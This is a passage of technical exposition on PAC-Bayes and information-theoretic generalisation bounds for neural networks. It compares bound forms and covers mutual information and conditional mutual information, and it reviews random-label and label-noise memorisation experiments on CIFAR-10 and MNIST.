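If a network's true error is p, the probability that it makes no errors on N fresh examples (q = 0) is (1−p)^N, which equals e^(−N·kl(0‖p)). More generally, N·kl(q‖p) measures how surprising an observed error rate q would be if the true rate were p.

Langford and Seeger proved a bound on this quantity in 2001. In the version that Dziugaite and Roy use, with probability at least 1−δ, for every Q,

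kl( L_train(Q) ‖ L_test(Q) ) ≤ c, where c = ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(N/δ) ) / (N−1).

The proof is the same as before except for step 1, now with f(w) = N·kl( L_train(w) ‖ L_test(w) ). For 0–1 loss, the number of training mistakes k has a binomial distribution. When we multiply the probability of k mistakes by e^(N·kl(k/N‖p)), the true error p cancels, leaving the probability of k mistakes for a network whose true error is exactly k/N. This probability is at most 1, and k has N+1 possible values, so the average of e^f is at most N+1, which is why the bound contains the logarithm of N. Maurer's *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (2004) lowered N+1 to 2√N and extended the result from 0–1 loss to any loss between 0 and 1.

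We bound the test error itself with the binary KL inverse, kl⁻¹(q|c), the largest p for which kl(q‖p) ≤ c. This is the highest true error rate compatible with the observed one. It has no simple formula in general, but a computer can find it quickly by trying values of p. At zero training error it equals 1 − e^(−c).

The square-root form is a simplification of this. Pinsker's inequality, 2(q−p)² ≤ kl(q‖p), turns the binary KL form into

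L_test(Q) ≤ L_train(Q) + √(c/2).

McAllester's original 1999 bound had this form, with somewhat larger constants. The form is easy to read, but Pinsker's inequality is loose when the errors are small. An observed error rate fluctuates much less when the true rate is 1% than when it is 50%, but the square-root form allows for the same fluctuation in both cases.

Catoni's form keeps β. In step 1 of the proof we replaced 1 − a·L_test(w) with the larger e^(−a·L_test(w)). Without that replacement, the result is

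L_test(Q) ≤ [ 1 − exp( −L_train(Q)/β − ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) )/N ) ] / ( 1 − e^(−1/β) ).

This bound is never worse than the linear form with the same β, and it holds for any positive β, including values below ½. McAllester shows that kl(q‖p) is the maximum of Catoni's comparison function over its parameter. The binary KL form therefore in effect picks the best β after seeing the data, which is why it includes the logarithm of N.

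### The forms compared

Take 10,000 examples, a divergence of 100 nats and δ = 0.05. For a posterior with no training error, the forms give these values:

- Linear with β = 1: 2 × (100 + 3.0)/10,000, or about 2.1%.
- Square-root: c is (100 + 12.2)/9,999 = 0.0112, and √(0.0112/2) is about 7.5%.
- Binary KL: 1 − e^(−0.0112), or about 1.1%.

All three bounds describe the same posterior and the same data. The square-root form would reach 1.1% only with more than 460,000 examples, if the divergence stayed at 100 nats. The ranking of the bounds changes when the training error is not zero.

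| Form | No training error | 2% training error | 10% training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, β = 1 | 2.1% | 6.1% | 22.1% |
| Linear, β = 3 | 3.7% | 6.1% | 15.7% |
| Catoni, β = 1 | 1.6% | 4.7% | 16.5% |
| Square-root | 7.5% | 9.5% | 17.5% |
| Binary KL | 1.1% | 4.9% | 15.1% |

At β = 1 the linear form doubles the training error, so it gives the loosest bound in the last column. At a training error of 2%, Catoni's form gives a slightly tighter bound than the binary KL form, because β = 1 suits that case and Catoni's form has no log N term. With β = 0.2, Catoni's form would give a bound of 1.03% when the training error is zero but 10.5% when it is 2%. The binary KL form is the safest choice when one can't predict the training error, and Alquier reports that no other comparison function seems to improve on it on average, apart from the logarithmic term.

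With no training error, the binary KL bound is close to KL(Q‖P)/N. McAllester argues that a union bound can do essentially no better for a single setting of the weights w, where the divergence is ln(1/P(w)), because the data cannot rule out rare mistakes that happened not to occur. By that standard, the linear form at β = 1 is loose by a factor of two. A much lower bound therefore needs a smaller divergence, and so a better prior or posterior, rather than a cleverer proof.

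When a network makes no training mistakes and its weights store as much information as the labels, the binary KL bound is roughly the error rate of uniform guessing. For K equally common classes, the labels hold N ln K nats, and a divergence of that size gives a bound of 1 − e^(−ln K) = 1 − 1/K, ignoring the small logarithmic term. For CIFAR-10, this is 90% at a divergence of about 115,000 nats. The linear form at β = 1 gives about 460% for the same network. It falls below 100% only when the divergence is less than about 25,000 nats, or 0.015 nats per weight of the small Inception network.

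### Why the bound must hold for every Q at once

McAllester's theorem states that, with probability at least 1−δ, the inequality holds simultaneously for all distributions Q. The Q that training produces depends on the data, so a guarantee for a Q fixed in advance would not apply to it.

If we chose Q before seeing the data, we could use it as the prior too, and the divergence would be zero. Only the ln(1/δ) term would remain, as in the bound for a single fixed network.

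Achille and colleagues word the theorem differently. They fix the weight distribution Q(w|D), along with β, δ and P, before stating that the bound holds with probability at least 1−δ. Read literally, this is the weak guarantee. But Q depends on the dataset D in their notation, so a more charitable reading is that they fix a rule for turning datasets into posteriors. Van Erven states a version of the theorem this way.

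If the theorem holds for every such rule, the second reading is as strong as McAllester's. Consider a rule that picks a Q that breaks the bound whenever one exists for the dataset. If the bound holds for this rule with probability at least 1−δ, then with the same probability no Q breaks the bound. Achille and colleagues need this stronger meaning because they find Q* by using the training data to search over posteriors.

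The bound holds for all Q at once because of the order of the steps in the proof. Step 3 applies Markov's inequality to a quantity that depends on P but not on Q. If the training set satisfies the resulting inequality, step 4 follows by algebra for every Q, with no added probability of failure. One can therefore try thousands of posteriors, minimise the bound itself by gradient descent, and report the lowest value without any correction. P and β cannot be chosen this way, because the proof requires them to be fixed before the data are seen.

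### Clipping the cross-entropy loss

The theorem requires a bounded loss, but the cross-entropy loss −ln p_w(y|x) has no upper limit, because the network can give the correct label a probability arbitrarily close to zero. Achille and colleagues assume a loss of at most 1 per example and cite McAllester for how to bound it. McAllester picks a threshold L_max and replaces any larger loss with L_max. With a threshold of 4.6 nats, for instance, every example whose correct label gets a probability below 1% has a loss of 4.6 nats.

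Dividing the clipped loss by L_max brings it into the range from 0 to 1. We can then apply the linear form and multiply back:

L_test(Q) ≤ 1/(1 − 1/(2β)) · [ L_train(Q) + (β·L_max/N)·( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) ].

Both errors are now averages of the clipped loss. The coefficient on the divergence rises from β to β·L_max, so the trade-off parameter in the matching objective of Achille and Soatto is β·L_max. Since β must exceed ½, this parameter must exceed L_max/2, which is 2.3 at a threshold of 4.6. Their objective is the length of a message when the parameter is 1, and that value corresponds to a linear bound only if the threshold is below 2 nats. With a threshold that low, the clipped loss is the same for all probabilities under 13.5%.

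A bound on the clipped loss also limits the error rate. When a network picks the wrong class, it gives the correct one a probability of at most ½, so the loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. As long as the clipping threshold is at least ln 2, the error rate is at most the clipped test loss divided by ln 2. The bound does not limit the ordinary cross-entropy on new data, which a few confident mistakes can make very large.

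A more direct method is to search for Q with one loss and compute the bound with another. This is valid because the theorem holds for every Q, however one finds it. Dziugaite and Roy searched with a smooth substitute for the 0–1 loss, then evaluated the binary KL form on the 0–1 loss itself, which needs no clipping. This gave them a bound below 100% for networks with far more weights than training examples.

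### A guarantee about a stochastic network

L_test(Q) is the error of a stochastic network, so the theorem does not bound the error of the ordinary network that uses the mean of Q. In principle, the mean could have high error even if the weights around it have low error. Dziugaite and Roy list tighter control over the mean network's error as a direction for further work.

The average test error also limits the error of other ways of using Q. If the average is at most 1.1%, then at most half of the draws can have an error of 2.2% or more. A vote among many draws also has an error of at most 2.2%, because the vote is wrong on an input only when at least half of the draws are wrong on it. This factor of two is a worst case, and voting often does better than the average draw. Alquier notes that for a convex loss, averaging the outputs never does worse than the average draw, so the original bound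 applies without the factor of two.

Alquier also gives a bound for weights drawn once from Q and then kept. It replaces the divergence with ln( Q(w)/P(w) ) at the drawn weights, and it holds with probability 1−δ over both the draw and the training set. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) contains single-draw versions of the binary KL and Catoni forms. These bounds apply to an ordinary deterministic network, provided its weights were drawn at random from Q. They hold for one rule for choosing Q, not for every Q at once, so they need a correction if one tries several posteriors and keeps the best result.

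## Mutual information, the value under the best possible prior

For a given training method, one of the priors that the PAC-Bayes theorem allows gives the lowest average divergence. That average is the mutual information I(w;D) between the weights and the dataset.

### The best prior

This follows from the identity between the average divergence and mutual information, which appeared earlier without a proof. Recall that Q̄ is the average of Q over datasets. To derive the identity, we split the logarithm in the divergence into two parts:

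ln( Q(w)/P(w) ) = ln( Q(w)/Q̄(w) ) + ln( Q̄(w)/P(w) ).

Now average over w drawn from Q, and then over datasets. The left-hand side becomes the average of KL(Q‖P). The first term on the right becomes the average of KL(Q‖Q̄), which is the definition of I(w;D). The second term depends on the dataset only through w, and after both averages w follows Q̄, so this term becomes KL(Q̄‖P). Hence

E_D[ KL(Q‖P) ] = I(w;D) + KL(Q̄‖P).

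Only the last term contains P, and it is zero when P equals Q̄. Achille and colleagues call Q̄ the adapted prior. Any other prior gives a value that is too high by KL(Q̄‖P) on average, although it can give a lower value than Q̄ for a particular dataset if it is close to that dataset's Q.

For example, a model with one weight might estimate the mean of 100 numbers drawn from a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1. Training returns their average, and Q is a Gaussian around that average with variance 0.01. The average varies from dataset to dataset with variance 1/100, so Q̄ has mean 1 and variance 0.02. Under a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, the average divergence is 2.313 nats. The mutual information accounts for only 0.347 nats of this, and the other 1.966 come from using this prior instead of Q̄.

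The mutual information also depends on which datasets we average over. If the true mean varies between tasks as a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, then Q̄ has variance 1.02 and the mutual information rises to 2.31 nats. Most of that is now information about the task, which a good model ought to have. Achille and colleagues allow for this kind of distribution over training sets, while the bounds below assume that all the datasets come from one fixed source.

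The identity holds Q fixed while P changes, but in Achille and Soatto's definition Q* is the best posterior for a given P. Moving the prior to Q̄ therefore changes Q*, which changes the average. One could alternate between updating the prior and updating the posterior, and each step would lower the expected value of C_β or leave it unchanged.

In practice nobody can compute Q̄, because it requires the posterior for every possible dataset, weighted by that dataset's probability. Someone who knew those probabilities could calculate the test error directly and would not need a bound. Achille and colleagues accept that the adapted prior is generally unrealistic and compute it only for their toy model.

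### Xu and Raginsky's bound

Mutual information has its own generalisation bound, which does not mention a prior. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved that for a loss between 0 and 1,

| E[ L_test(w) − L_train(w) ] | ≤ √( I(w;D) / 2N ).

The average on the left is over datasets and any randomness in training. A more general version replaces the range of the loss with a limit on how heavy its tails are, so it also covers some unbounded losses.

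The proof applies the change-of-measure inequality from the previous section to pairs of weights and datasets. In a real pair, the weights come from training on that dataset. In a shuffled pair, they come from training on a different one, so the dataset is fresh to them and its average loss is an honest estimate of test error. The KL divergence between real and shuffled pairs is exactly I(w;D). For any λ > 0, the inequality gives

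λ · (average gap) ≤ I(w;D) + λ²/8N,

where the last term comes from the concentration of averages on fresh data. Dividing by λ and choosing the best λ gives the square root.

With 10,000 examples and 100 nats of mutual information, Xu and Raginsky's bound on the average gap is 7.1 percentage points. The square-root PAC-Bayes bound gives a similar figure, 7.5 points, for a divergence of 100 nats, but it uses the divergence for the dataset in hand and fails for at most a fraction δ of datasets, whereas Xu and Raginsky's bound limits only an average over possible datasets. A mutual information of 100 nats could mean a divergence of zero for 99% of datasets and 10,000 nats for the rest, and one can't tell from the average which kind of dataset one has.

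Xu and Raginsky also give a version that holds with high probability, but it divides the mutual information by the permitted failure probability, whereas PAC-Bayes only adds the logarithm of its inverse. For the same 10,000 examples and 100 nats, a failure probability of 5% raises the bound to 63 points. At 0.1% the bound is far above 100 points, while the PAC-Bayes figure rises only from 7.5 to 7.6.

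Like Achille and Soatto, Xu and Raginsky replaced mutual information with the average of KL(Q‖P) for an arbitrary P. The best Q is again proportional to P(w)e^(−L_D(w)/β), and drawing weights from it is known as the Gibbs algorithm. For a loss between 0 and 1, the algorithm's average generalisation gap is at most 1/(2β), or 0.05 at β = 10, regardless of the number of weights. This bound does not guarantee a low training error.

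Achille and colleagues describe this line of work as "orthogonal and complementary" to theirs, since they do not aim to add another generalisation bound. They point out that the Gibbs algorithm is impractical for a real deep network, and that several of the information-theoretic results hold only in expectation. Xu and Raginsky's Q is also the actual distribution of the training algorithm's output, not a choice of code. But Achille and colleagues' advantage on single datasets comes from the PAC-Bayes theorem, and their result about the adapted prior is also a statement about averages.

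### Infinite information

In the example of the 100 numbers, the mutual information is ½ ln(1 + 0.01/s²), where s² is the variance of Q. It is 0.35 nats at a variance of 0.01, 2.31 at 0.0001 and 4.61 at one millionth. If training returns the exact average, with no noise, the mutual information is infinite, even though the average of 100 numbers is a very reliable estimate.

Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, trace the problem of infinite mutual information to the data. A real number has infinitely many digits, so a model that reveals one training example exactly contains infinite information. This is harmless for generalisation, because one example among thousands hardly affects the training error. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026) also notes that mutual information can easily be infinite where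 generalisation is easy to prove. Computers store numbers with finitely many digits, which makes the information finite, but it can still be as large as the entropy of the whole dataset.

Steinke and Zakynthinou's remedy is to ask how well someone could recognise the training examples instead of how well they could reconstruct them:

1. Draw 2N examples and arrange them in N pairs.
2. Toss a fair coin for each pair to decide which member goes into the training set. The other member is a "ghost", which exists only in the analysis.
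3. Train on the N chosen examples.
4. Show an observer all N pairs and the trained weights, and measure how much the weights reveal about the coin tosses.

This last quantity is the conditional mutual information, or CMI. There are only N coins, so it can't exceed N bits, or N ln 2 nats. CMI is also the average divergence from the best prior that may depend on the 2N examples but not on the coins. It is never larger than I(w;D), because Q̄ is one of the priors allowed.

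For a loss between 0 and 1, Steinke and Zakynthinou bound the average gap by √(2·CMI/N). The table gives the bound for four learners with 10,000 training examples made of real numbers.

| Learner | I(w;D) | CMI (nats) | Bound on average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the data | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Returns the smallest positive example as a threshold | infinite | at most 9.9 | 4.5 points |
| Stores the first 100 examples | infinite | 69 | 11.8 points |
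| Returns the exact average | infinite | 6,931 | 118 points |

The threshold learner classifies a number as positive if it is at least as large as the smallest positive training example. Its output depends on one example, and Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that a learner whose output depends on k examples has a CMI of at most k ln(2N). When a true threshold exists, the learner also makes no training mistakes, so their sharper bound for that case, 3·CMI/N, limits its average test error to 0.3%.

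The repair fails in the last row. An observer who knows all the pairs can compute the average for every possible sequence of coin tosses. When the data are continuous, these averages are all different, so the exact average reveals every toss. The CMI is then as large as it can be, and the bound is vacuous. *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024) notes the same drawback for many natural deterministic algorithms.

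Like Xu and Raginsky's bound, these bounds hold on average over datasets. Steinke and Zakynthinou can use Markov's inequality to turn them into bounds that hold with high probability, but the resulting bounds again grow much faster than logarithmically as the permitted failure probability falls. *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (Lu, Frey and colleagues, 2026) derives a family of bounds that connects the two measures. The number of held-out examples varies across the family, and as it grows without limit, the gap between the conditional bounds and the older ones closes.

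### Easy problems with large information

A small amount of information guarantees a small average gap, but a learner can also do well on new data when its weights contain a lot of information about the training data. A series of papers shows this in stochastic convex optimisation, where the loss on each example is a convex function of the weights, so it curves upwards or is flat in every direction. The weights lie in a ball of fixed radius, and the loss can change only at a limited rate as they move.

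Theorists use this setting as a simple stand-in for networks with more weights than training examples. Some methods that fit the training set overfit badly unless the number of examples grows with the number of weights, d. Others, including stochastic gradient descent, come within ε of the lowest possible test loss using on the order of 1/ε² examples, whatever d is. This gap is called the excess error. A good theory of generalisation should explain why the second group succeeds.

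In *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022) proved that bounds based on mutual information, CMI or PAC-Bayes could not establish the best possible worst-case rate for gradient descent. They also examined the common tactic of adding Gaussian noise to the final weights, and concluded that the analysis needs new ideas.

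That left open whether some other algorithm could learn equally well with less information. Livni (2023), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, ruled this out for mutual information. In Livni's problem, each example z is a list of d numbers, each either +1/√d or −1/√d, and each position has its own unknown bias towards plus or minus. The loss is the squared distance ‖w − z‖², so the best w is the mean of the distribution. The problem is easy to learn, because averaging N examples gives an expected excess error of at most 1/N for any d.

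Livni nevertheless proved that for every algorithm that reaches excess error ε with N examples, there are biases for which I(w;D) is at least of order d/(ε⁵N⁶). With N and ε fixed, the information therefore grows at least in proportion to d. The proof uses a "fingerprinting" lemma from research on privacy. If an algorithm estimates an unknown bias well, its output must correlate with its training examples, which requires a little information. These small amounts add up over the d biases.

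Xu and Raginsky's bound therefore grows with √d on a problem where the true gap does not depend on d. *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (Bu, Zou and Veeravalli, 2019) refines the bound by measuring the information about each example separately, but the refined bound also grows with √d. Livni argues that adding noise can't fix this, because noise strong enough to remove the information also ruins the accuracy.

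The theorem describes how the information grows with d, and it has no practical consequence at realistic sizes. For 1,000 examples and an excess error of 0.01, the constants in the proof guarantee one nat of information only when d exceeds about 10³⁶. Attias and colleagues raise a different objection, that a single example in this problem can hold d bits, so a large mutual information might come from memorising just one example.

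Their theorem removes this possibility by using CMI, in which each example counts for at most one bit. The examples are the same lists of signs, but the loss is minus the inner product of w and z. They prove that, for every algorithm that reliably reaches excess error ε, there is a data distribution for which the CMI is at least of order 1/ε², provided d is at least of order N² ln N. The best algorithms need only about 1/ε² examples, so for them the CMI is a constant fraction of N. The bound √(2·CMI/N) therefore does not shrink as N grows, while the true error falls towards zero.

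An algorithm with more data than necessary can avoid this by learning from a random subset of about 1/ε² examples and ignoring the rest. Its CMI stays the same as N grows, so the bound shrinks, but the extra data is wasted.

Attias and colleagues also show that the information is about identifiable training examples. They construct an adversary that sees the trained weights, knows the data distribution, and judges whether a given example was in the training set. For the most data-efficient learners, the adversary identifies a constant fraction of the training examples and rarely mistakes a new example for one of them.

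These results also limit PAC-Bayes bounds. The average of KL(Q‖P) is at least I(w;D) for every fixed prior, by the identity at the start of this section, and I(w;D) is at least the CMI. Drawing a stochastic network's weights from Q is a learning algorithm. If it learns one of these problems accurately, the lower bounds apply to it, so no prior chosen without data can make its average divergence small on the hard distribution.

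### Replies from 2025 and 2026

Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, reply that one should measure the information in a compressed copy of the model. They use a random matrix to project the weights onto far fewer dimensions, add noise, and map the result back. If the copy has nearly the same generalisation gap as the original, the copy's CMI bound plus a small correction also bounds the original's gap. On the problems of Livni and of Attias and colleagues, projecting to a single dimension is enough to give a bound of order 1/√N for every algorithm and every d.

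This is consistent with the lower bounds because key steps in the proof by Attias and colleagues no longer apply once the compressed copy leaves the ball that the original weights lie in. The copy matches the original weights on average, but its squared length grows roughly as d divided by the number of dimensions kept, so it soon leaves the ball. The method suits these problems because the gap depends on the weights only through inner products with the data, which a random projection preserves on average.

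The reply shows that the failure is not inherent to CMI, but Livni had already pointed out that classical arguments, which do not use information, give the same 1/√N rate for this kind of loss. Sefidgaran and colleagues extend their method to some non-convex problems with a similar linear structure, at a slower rate of N^(−1/4), and leave more general learning problems open.

Another possible way around the problem is to measure less of the model's output. An observer could see only the difference between the model's losses on the two members of each pair, instead of the weights. The information in these differences is the smallest of the standard conditional measures. Yueksel (2026), in *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information*, proved that even this quantity must be of order N bits for some distribution if the learner is accurate and uses no more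 data than it needs. The theorem covers a class of linear models that includes regularised logistic regression, with d at least proportional to N. A computer has checked the proof in the language Lean.

This happens because the standard bound does not account for how small the differences in loss are. A trained model has a slightly lower loss on the example it has seen, and the sign of even a tiny difference can reveal the coin flip. The bound multiplies this information by the full range of the loss. Rescaling by the typical size of the differences gives a bound of the right order, but that typical size is already a bound of the same order, so the information adds nothing. As with Livni's theorem, the constants are weak, and in one case that Yueksel works out, the proof guarantees only about 0.0004 bits per example.

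### Do the negative results reach deep networks?

None of these theorems applies directly to a deep network. They are for losses that are convex or nearly linear in the weights, and each proves that there is a distribution that is hard for the given learner. A network trained on photographs learns from one particular distribution, and its weights might contain much less information than in the worst case. Attias and colleagues connect their results to deep learning by analogy, since large networks also generalise well while memorising much of their training data.

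The theorems show that not every learner with low test error has little information in its weights. A large divergence for a real network may therefore be a correct measurement and still not explain why the network works. One has to calculate the divergence for each network to know whether it is small enough for a useful bound.

He, Yu and Goldfeld (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, observe that earlier mutual-information bounds ignored depth, and try to use the network's structure. Their bound has a version for each layer, which measures the information that remains in that layer's outputs, and each version is at least as tight as the one for the layer before. To quantify the improvement, they need randomness inside the network, such as dropout, which switches off units at random during training. If every layer is a one-to-one function of the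 previous one, all the versions are equal. They evaluate their bounds only on small examples, such as separating two Gaussian clusters, and in one of these a deeper, narrower network generalises better.

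## What the measure shows on random labels

Random labels can test the measure because, unlike with most datasets, we know how much information a trained network should contain. If each image's label is drawn at random from ten possible labels, the image gives no clue to it, so a network that reproduces the label must have stored all ln 10 = 2.30 nats of it. Achille and Soatto ran this test in the 2018 version of their paper.

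### The four terms of the loss

Write x and y for all the training images and all their labels, and θ for the unknown parameters of the distribution that they come from. The conditional entropy H(y|x,θ) is the average number of nats it takes to specify the labels to someone who knows x and θ. In this notation, Achille and Soatto's split of the expected cross-entropy loss into four terms, summed over the training set, is

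H(y|x,θ) + I(θ;y|x,w) + E[ KL( p(y|x,w) ‖ p_w(y|x) ) ] − I(y;w|x,θ).

The four terms are, in order, the unavoidable error, what the weights have not learned, the mismatch between the model's predictions and the best predictions p(y|x,w) that the weights allow, and the memorised information.

The loss equals H(y|x,w) plus the mismatch term, so the proof only needs to split H(y|x,w) into the other three terms. The entropy H(y|x,w,θ) equals H(y|x,w) − I(θ;y|x,w) when we condition on θ last, and H(y|x,θ) − I(y;w|x,θ) when we condition on w last. Setting these equal and solving for H(y|x,w) gives the result.

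The last term measures memorisation because θ already specifies everything general about how labels relate to images. If the weights still help to predict the training labels when θ is known, they must contain details of this particular training set, which are no use on new images.

With N random labels from ten classes, the first term is N ln 10 and the second is zero. A network that gives every class a probability of 10% has a loss of N ln 10. A network must memorise N ln 10 nats to fit every label perfectly and so reach zero loss. The memorised information therefore grows in proportion to N, whereas learning the distribution requires at most the information in θ, which does not depend on N.

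### Why memorising should stop paying at β = 1

Memorising one random label lowers the loss by 2.30 nats but adds 2.30 nats of information to the weights, which raises the objective by β times 2.30. Each memorised label therefore lowers the objective by 1.15 nats at β = 0.5 and raises it by 2.30 nats at β = 2. The net change is the same for every label, so the best solution should switch from memorising all of them to memorising none at β = 1, whatever the architecture or the number of examples.

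Half of this prediction, the case β ≥ 1, is certain. By the decomposition, the expected loss on random labels is at least N ln 10 minus the memorised information. The average divergence from any fixed prior is at least the memorised information. The objective therefore can't fall below N ln 10 on average when β ≥ 1, and a network can get close to that value by ignoring the data. The coding interpretation gives the same result. At β = 1 the objective is the length of a message that contains the labels, and no code shortens random labels on average.

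The other half, that the network will memorise everything when β is slightly below 1, depends on how efficiently its weights store labels under the chosen prior and family of posteriors. If a label took 5 nats to store, memorising it would lower the objective only when β was below 2.30/5 = 0.46. An experiment on random labels mostly tests this efficiency.

### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Achille and Soatto trained a small version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on random CIFAR-10 labels without data augmentation or weight decay. They varied β and the number of training images. At every training-set size, the switch from fitting the labels to not fitting them came near β = 1. They interpolated their accuracy map between runs, so it does not locate the switch precisely.

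They then compared three architectures on 10,000 images, with β between 0.01 and 100. All three stopped fitting the labels somewhat below β = 1, as expected if storage is slightly inefficient. A ResNet, which has shortcut connections between layers, had a sharp transition close to 1.

With the true labels, the network could still fit the data over a wide range of β above 1, because one piece of information can help predict the labels of many images. For example, a rule that takes 1,000 nats to store and predicts all 50,000 labels would save 115,000 nats of loss, so it would be worth storing until β reaches 115. Test accuracy was highest near β = 1.

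Another experiment used a fixed β of 0.1 and 30,000 training images, with a growing share of the labels randomised. The measured information rose with that share. With fully random labels it was about 3 nats per image higher than with the true ones, while a random label contains 2.30 nats. Some excess is unsurprising, since a β of 0.1 penalises information only weakly and a simple posterior may store labels inefficiently. The increase is still about the right size, whereas a count of weights would not reflect it at all, because the count stays the same throughout.

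Finally, they looked at test error with the true labels. It levelled off instead of rising when they widened a convolutional network. When they varied β, it followed the textbook U-shaped curve, with underfitting at low information and overfitting at high information. This is weaker evidence than the random-label results, because β sets the strength of a penalty on the network, and many other penalties also raise test error when they are too weak or too strong.

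### The log-uniform prior

These experiments used the 1/|w| prior mentioned earlier, which is flat on the scale of ln|w|. Achille and Soatto chose it because it does not depend on the units of the weights and, they argued, resembles the distribution of weights in trained networks. For the posterior they multiplied each trained weight by random noise, so that ln|w| has a Gaussian distribution with variance α. The information is then

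−½ Σᵢ ln αᵢ + C.

Restricting the prior to a range of length R on the scale of ln|w| shows the effect of the arbitrary constant C. For a weight whose sign is fixed, the divergence is then ln R − ½ ln(2πeα), as long as the posterior lies well inside the range. With 10% noise, α is about 0.01. If the prior allows sizes from 10⁻¹⁰ to 1, R is 23.0 and the divergence is 4.02 nats. Extending the lower limit to 10⁻²⁰ doubles R and adds 0.69 nats per weight, even though the network has not changed.

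As with a wide Gaussian prior, the width cancels out when we compare networks with the same number of weights. Reducing α from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds 2.30 nats for any R, and the 3 nats per image in the random-label experiment is also a difference of this kind. But a PAC-Bayes bound depends on the total, which is infinite when R is infinite, so Achille and Soatto's bound was vacuous. They noted that a finite range would fix this in principle and that a Gaussian prior would be simpler, but considered computing a good bound outside the scope of their paper.

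### Overfitting requires information

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018) proved in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* that a classifier that overfits must contain a minimum amount of information. They treat the trained classifier as random because the training set is random, and derive a lower bound on its entropy.

The proof uses the N pairs and coin tosses of conditional mutual information. If the classifier overfits, it is right more often on training examples than on new ones, so its mistakes reveal something about the coins. It must have stored whatever they reveal. With L_train and L_test now standing for averages over training sets, the result is

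entropy ≥ N [ ln 2 − m·h(p) − (1−m)·h(q) ],

where m is the mean of L_train and L_test, and h(p) = −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p). Given equal numbers of old and new examples, p is the probability that a misclassified one came from the training set, L_train/(L_train + L_test). The probability for a correctly classified one is q = (1−L_train)/(2 − L_train − L_test).

For a classifier with no training errors and a test error of 90%, the minimum is 0.53 nats per example, or about 26,300 nats for 50,000 images. At a test error of 14%, it is 0.05 nats per example, or 2,600 nats for the same number of images. The argument also applies to conditional mutual information, so the average KL(Q‖P) cannot be lower than these values for any fixed prior.

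This is the contrapositive of a generalisation bound, so a large generalisation gap implies a lot of information in the weights. But the weights can contain a lot of information without a large gap, as the convex problems in the previous section showed.

The theorem is too weak to limit compression much in practice, since 26,300 nats would fit in a file of under 5 kilobytes. Zhou and colleagues therefore also trained a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with different shares of random labels, reaching 100% training accuracy each time, and then pruned the networks by setting weights to zero. To their surprise, they could remove half the weights with almost no loss of training accuracy, even when every label was random. When they removed more than half, accuracy fell faster the more labels were random. This result agrees with Achille and Soatto's measurements and doesn't rely on their prior, but it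 tests only one method of compression.

### Limiting what the weights learn from wrong labels

Real datasets often contain wrong labels, and a network can memorise those too. Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights*, studied the memorisation term for a fixed data distribution, where it becomes I(w;y|x). They proved that a network with little of this information must make mistakes on noisy training labels. If 80% of the MNIST labels are changed to random wrong ones, a network with no memorised information gets at least 80% of the training labels wrong on average, the error rate of a perfect digit classifier. Memorising one bit per example lowers this minimum to 40.5%.

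They also pointed out that Xu and Raginsky's bound doesn't improve as the dataset grows if the network fits noise, because the network memorises an amount of information proportional to N and the bound divides that information by N. At one bit per example, the bound is 59 percentage points or more for any N.

To limit memorisation, they trained a second network to predict the classifier's gradients from the images alone, and updated the classifier with those predictions. The table shows test accuracy for standard training and for the best of several variants of their method.

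| Training labels | Standard | Predicted gradients |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 80% wrong | 87.2% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10, all original | 92.7% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% wrong | 81.0% | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 80% wrong | 38.8% | 44.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% wrong | 44.9% | 60.8% |

Unlike the studies above, this one intervenes to reduce memorisation and finds that test accuracy improves. However, it does not isolate the effect of information. Harutyunyan and colleagues did not measure I(w;y|x) in the trained networks, and the second network learns from the true gradients, so it can pass on label information if it overfits. On the MNIST task, adding noise to the ordinary gradients, which should also remove information, lowered accuracy to 85.3% or 74.5%, depending on the type of noise. Accuracy seems to depend on which information is removed as well as how much.

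### Predicting which ordinary network generalises better

Practitioners usually choose between networks trained on the same data with different settings, whose generalisation gaps are much closer together than those of networks trained on true and random labels. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) warned in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* that varying the share of random labels is therefore an artificial test, and ran a more realistic one. They trained over 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, varying seven settings such as depth, width and learning rate, and compared 40 measures of complexity.

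Jiang and colleagues' basic score was Kendall's τ. It is the share of network pairs in which the network with the higher complexity also has the larger generalisation gap, minus the share in which it has the smaller gap, so it runs from −1 to 1. A high τ can be misleading, since a measure based only on the network's depth would score 0.36. They therefore also computed τ while changing one setting at a time and averaged the results. Depth alone gets 0.11 on this second score.

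PAC-Bayes measures and others based on sharpness (how fast the loss rises as the weights change) predicted generalisation best overall. Many measures based on the size of the weights did worse than chance, giving higher complexity to the networks that generalised better. The PAC-Bayes measures are related to the information in the weights, but Jiang and colleagues did not minimise C_β for each network, so their results support Achille and Soatto's definition only indirectly.

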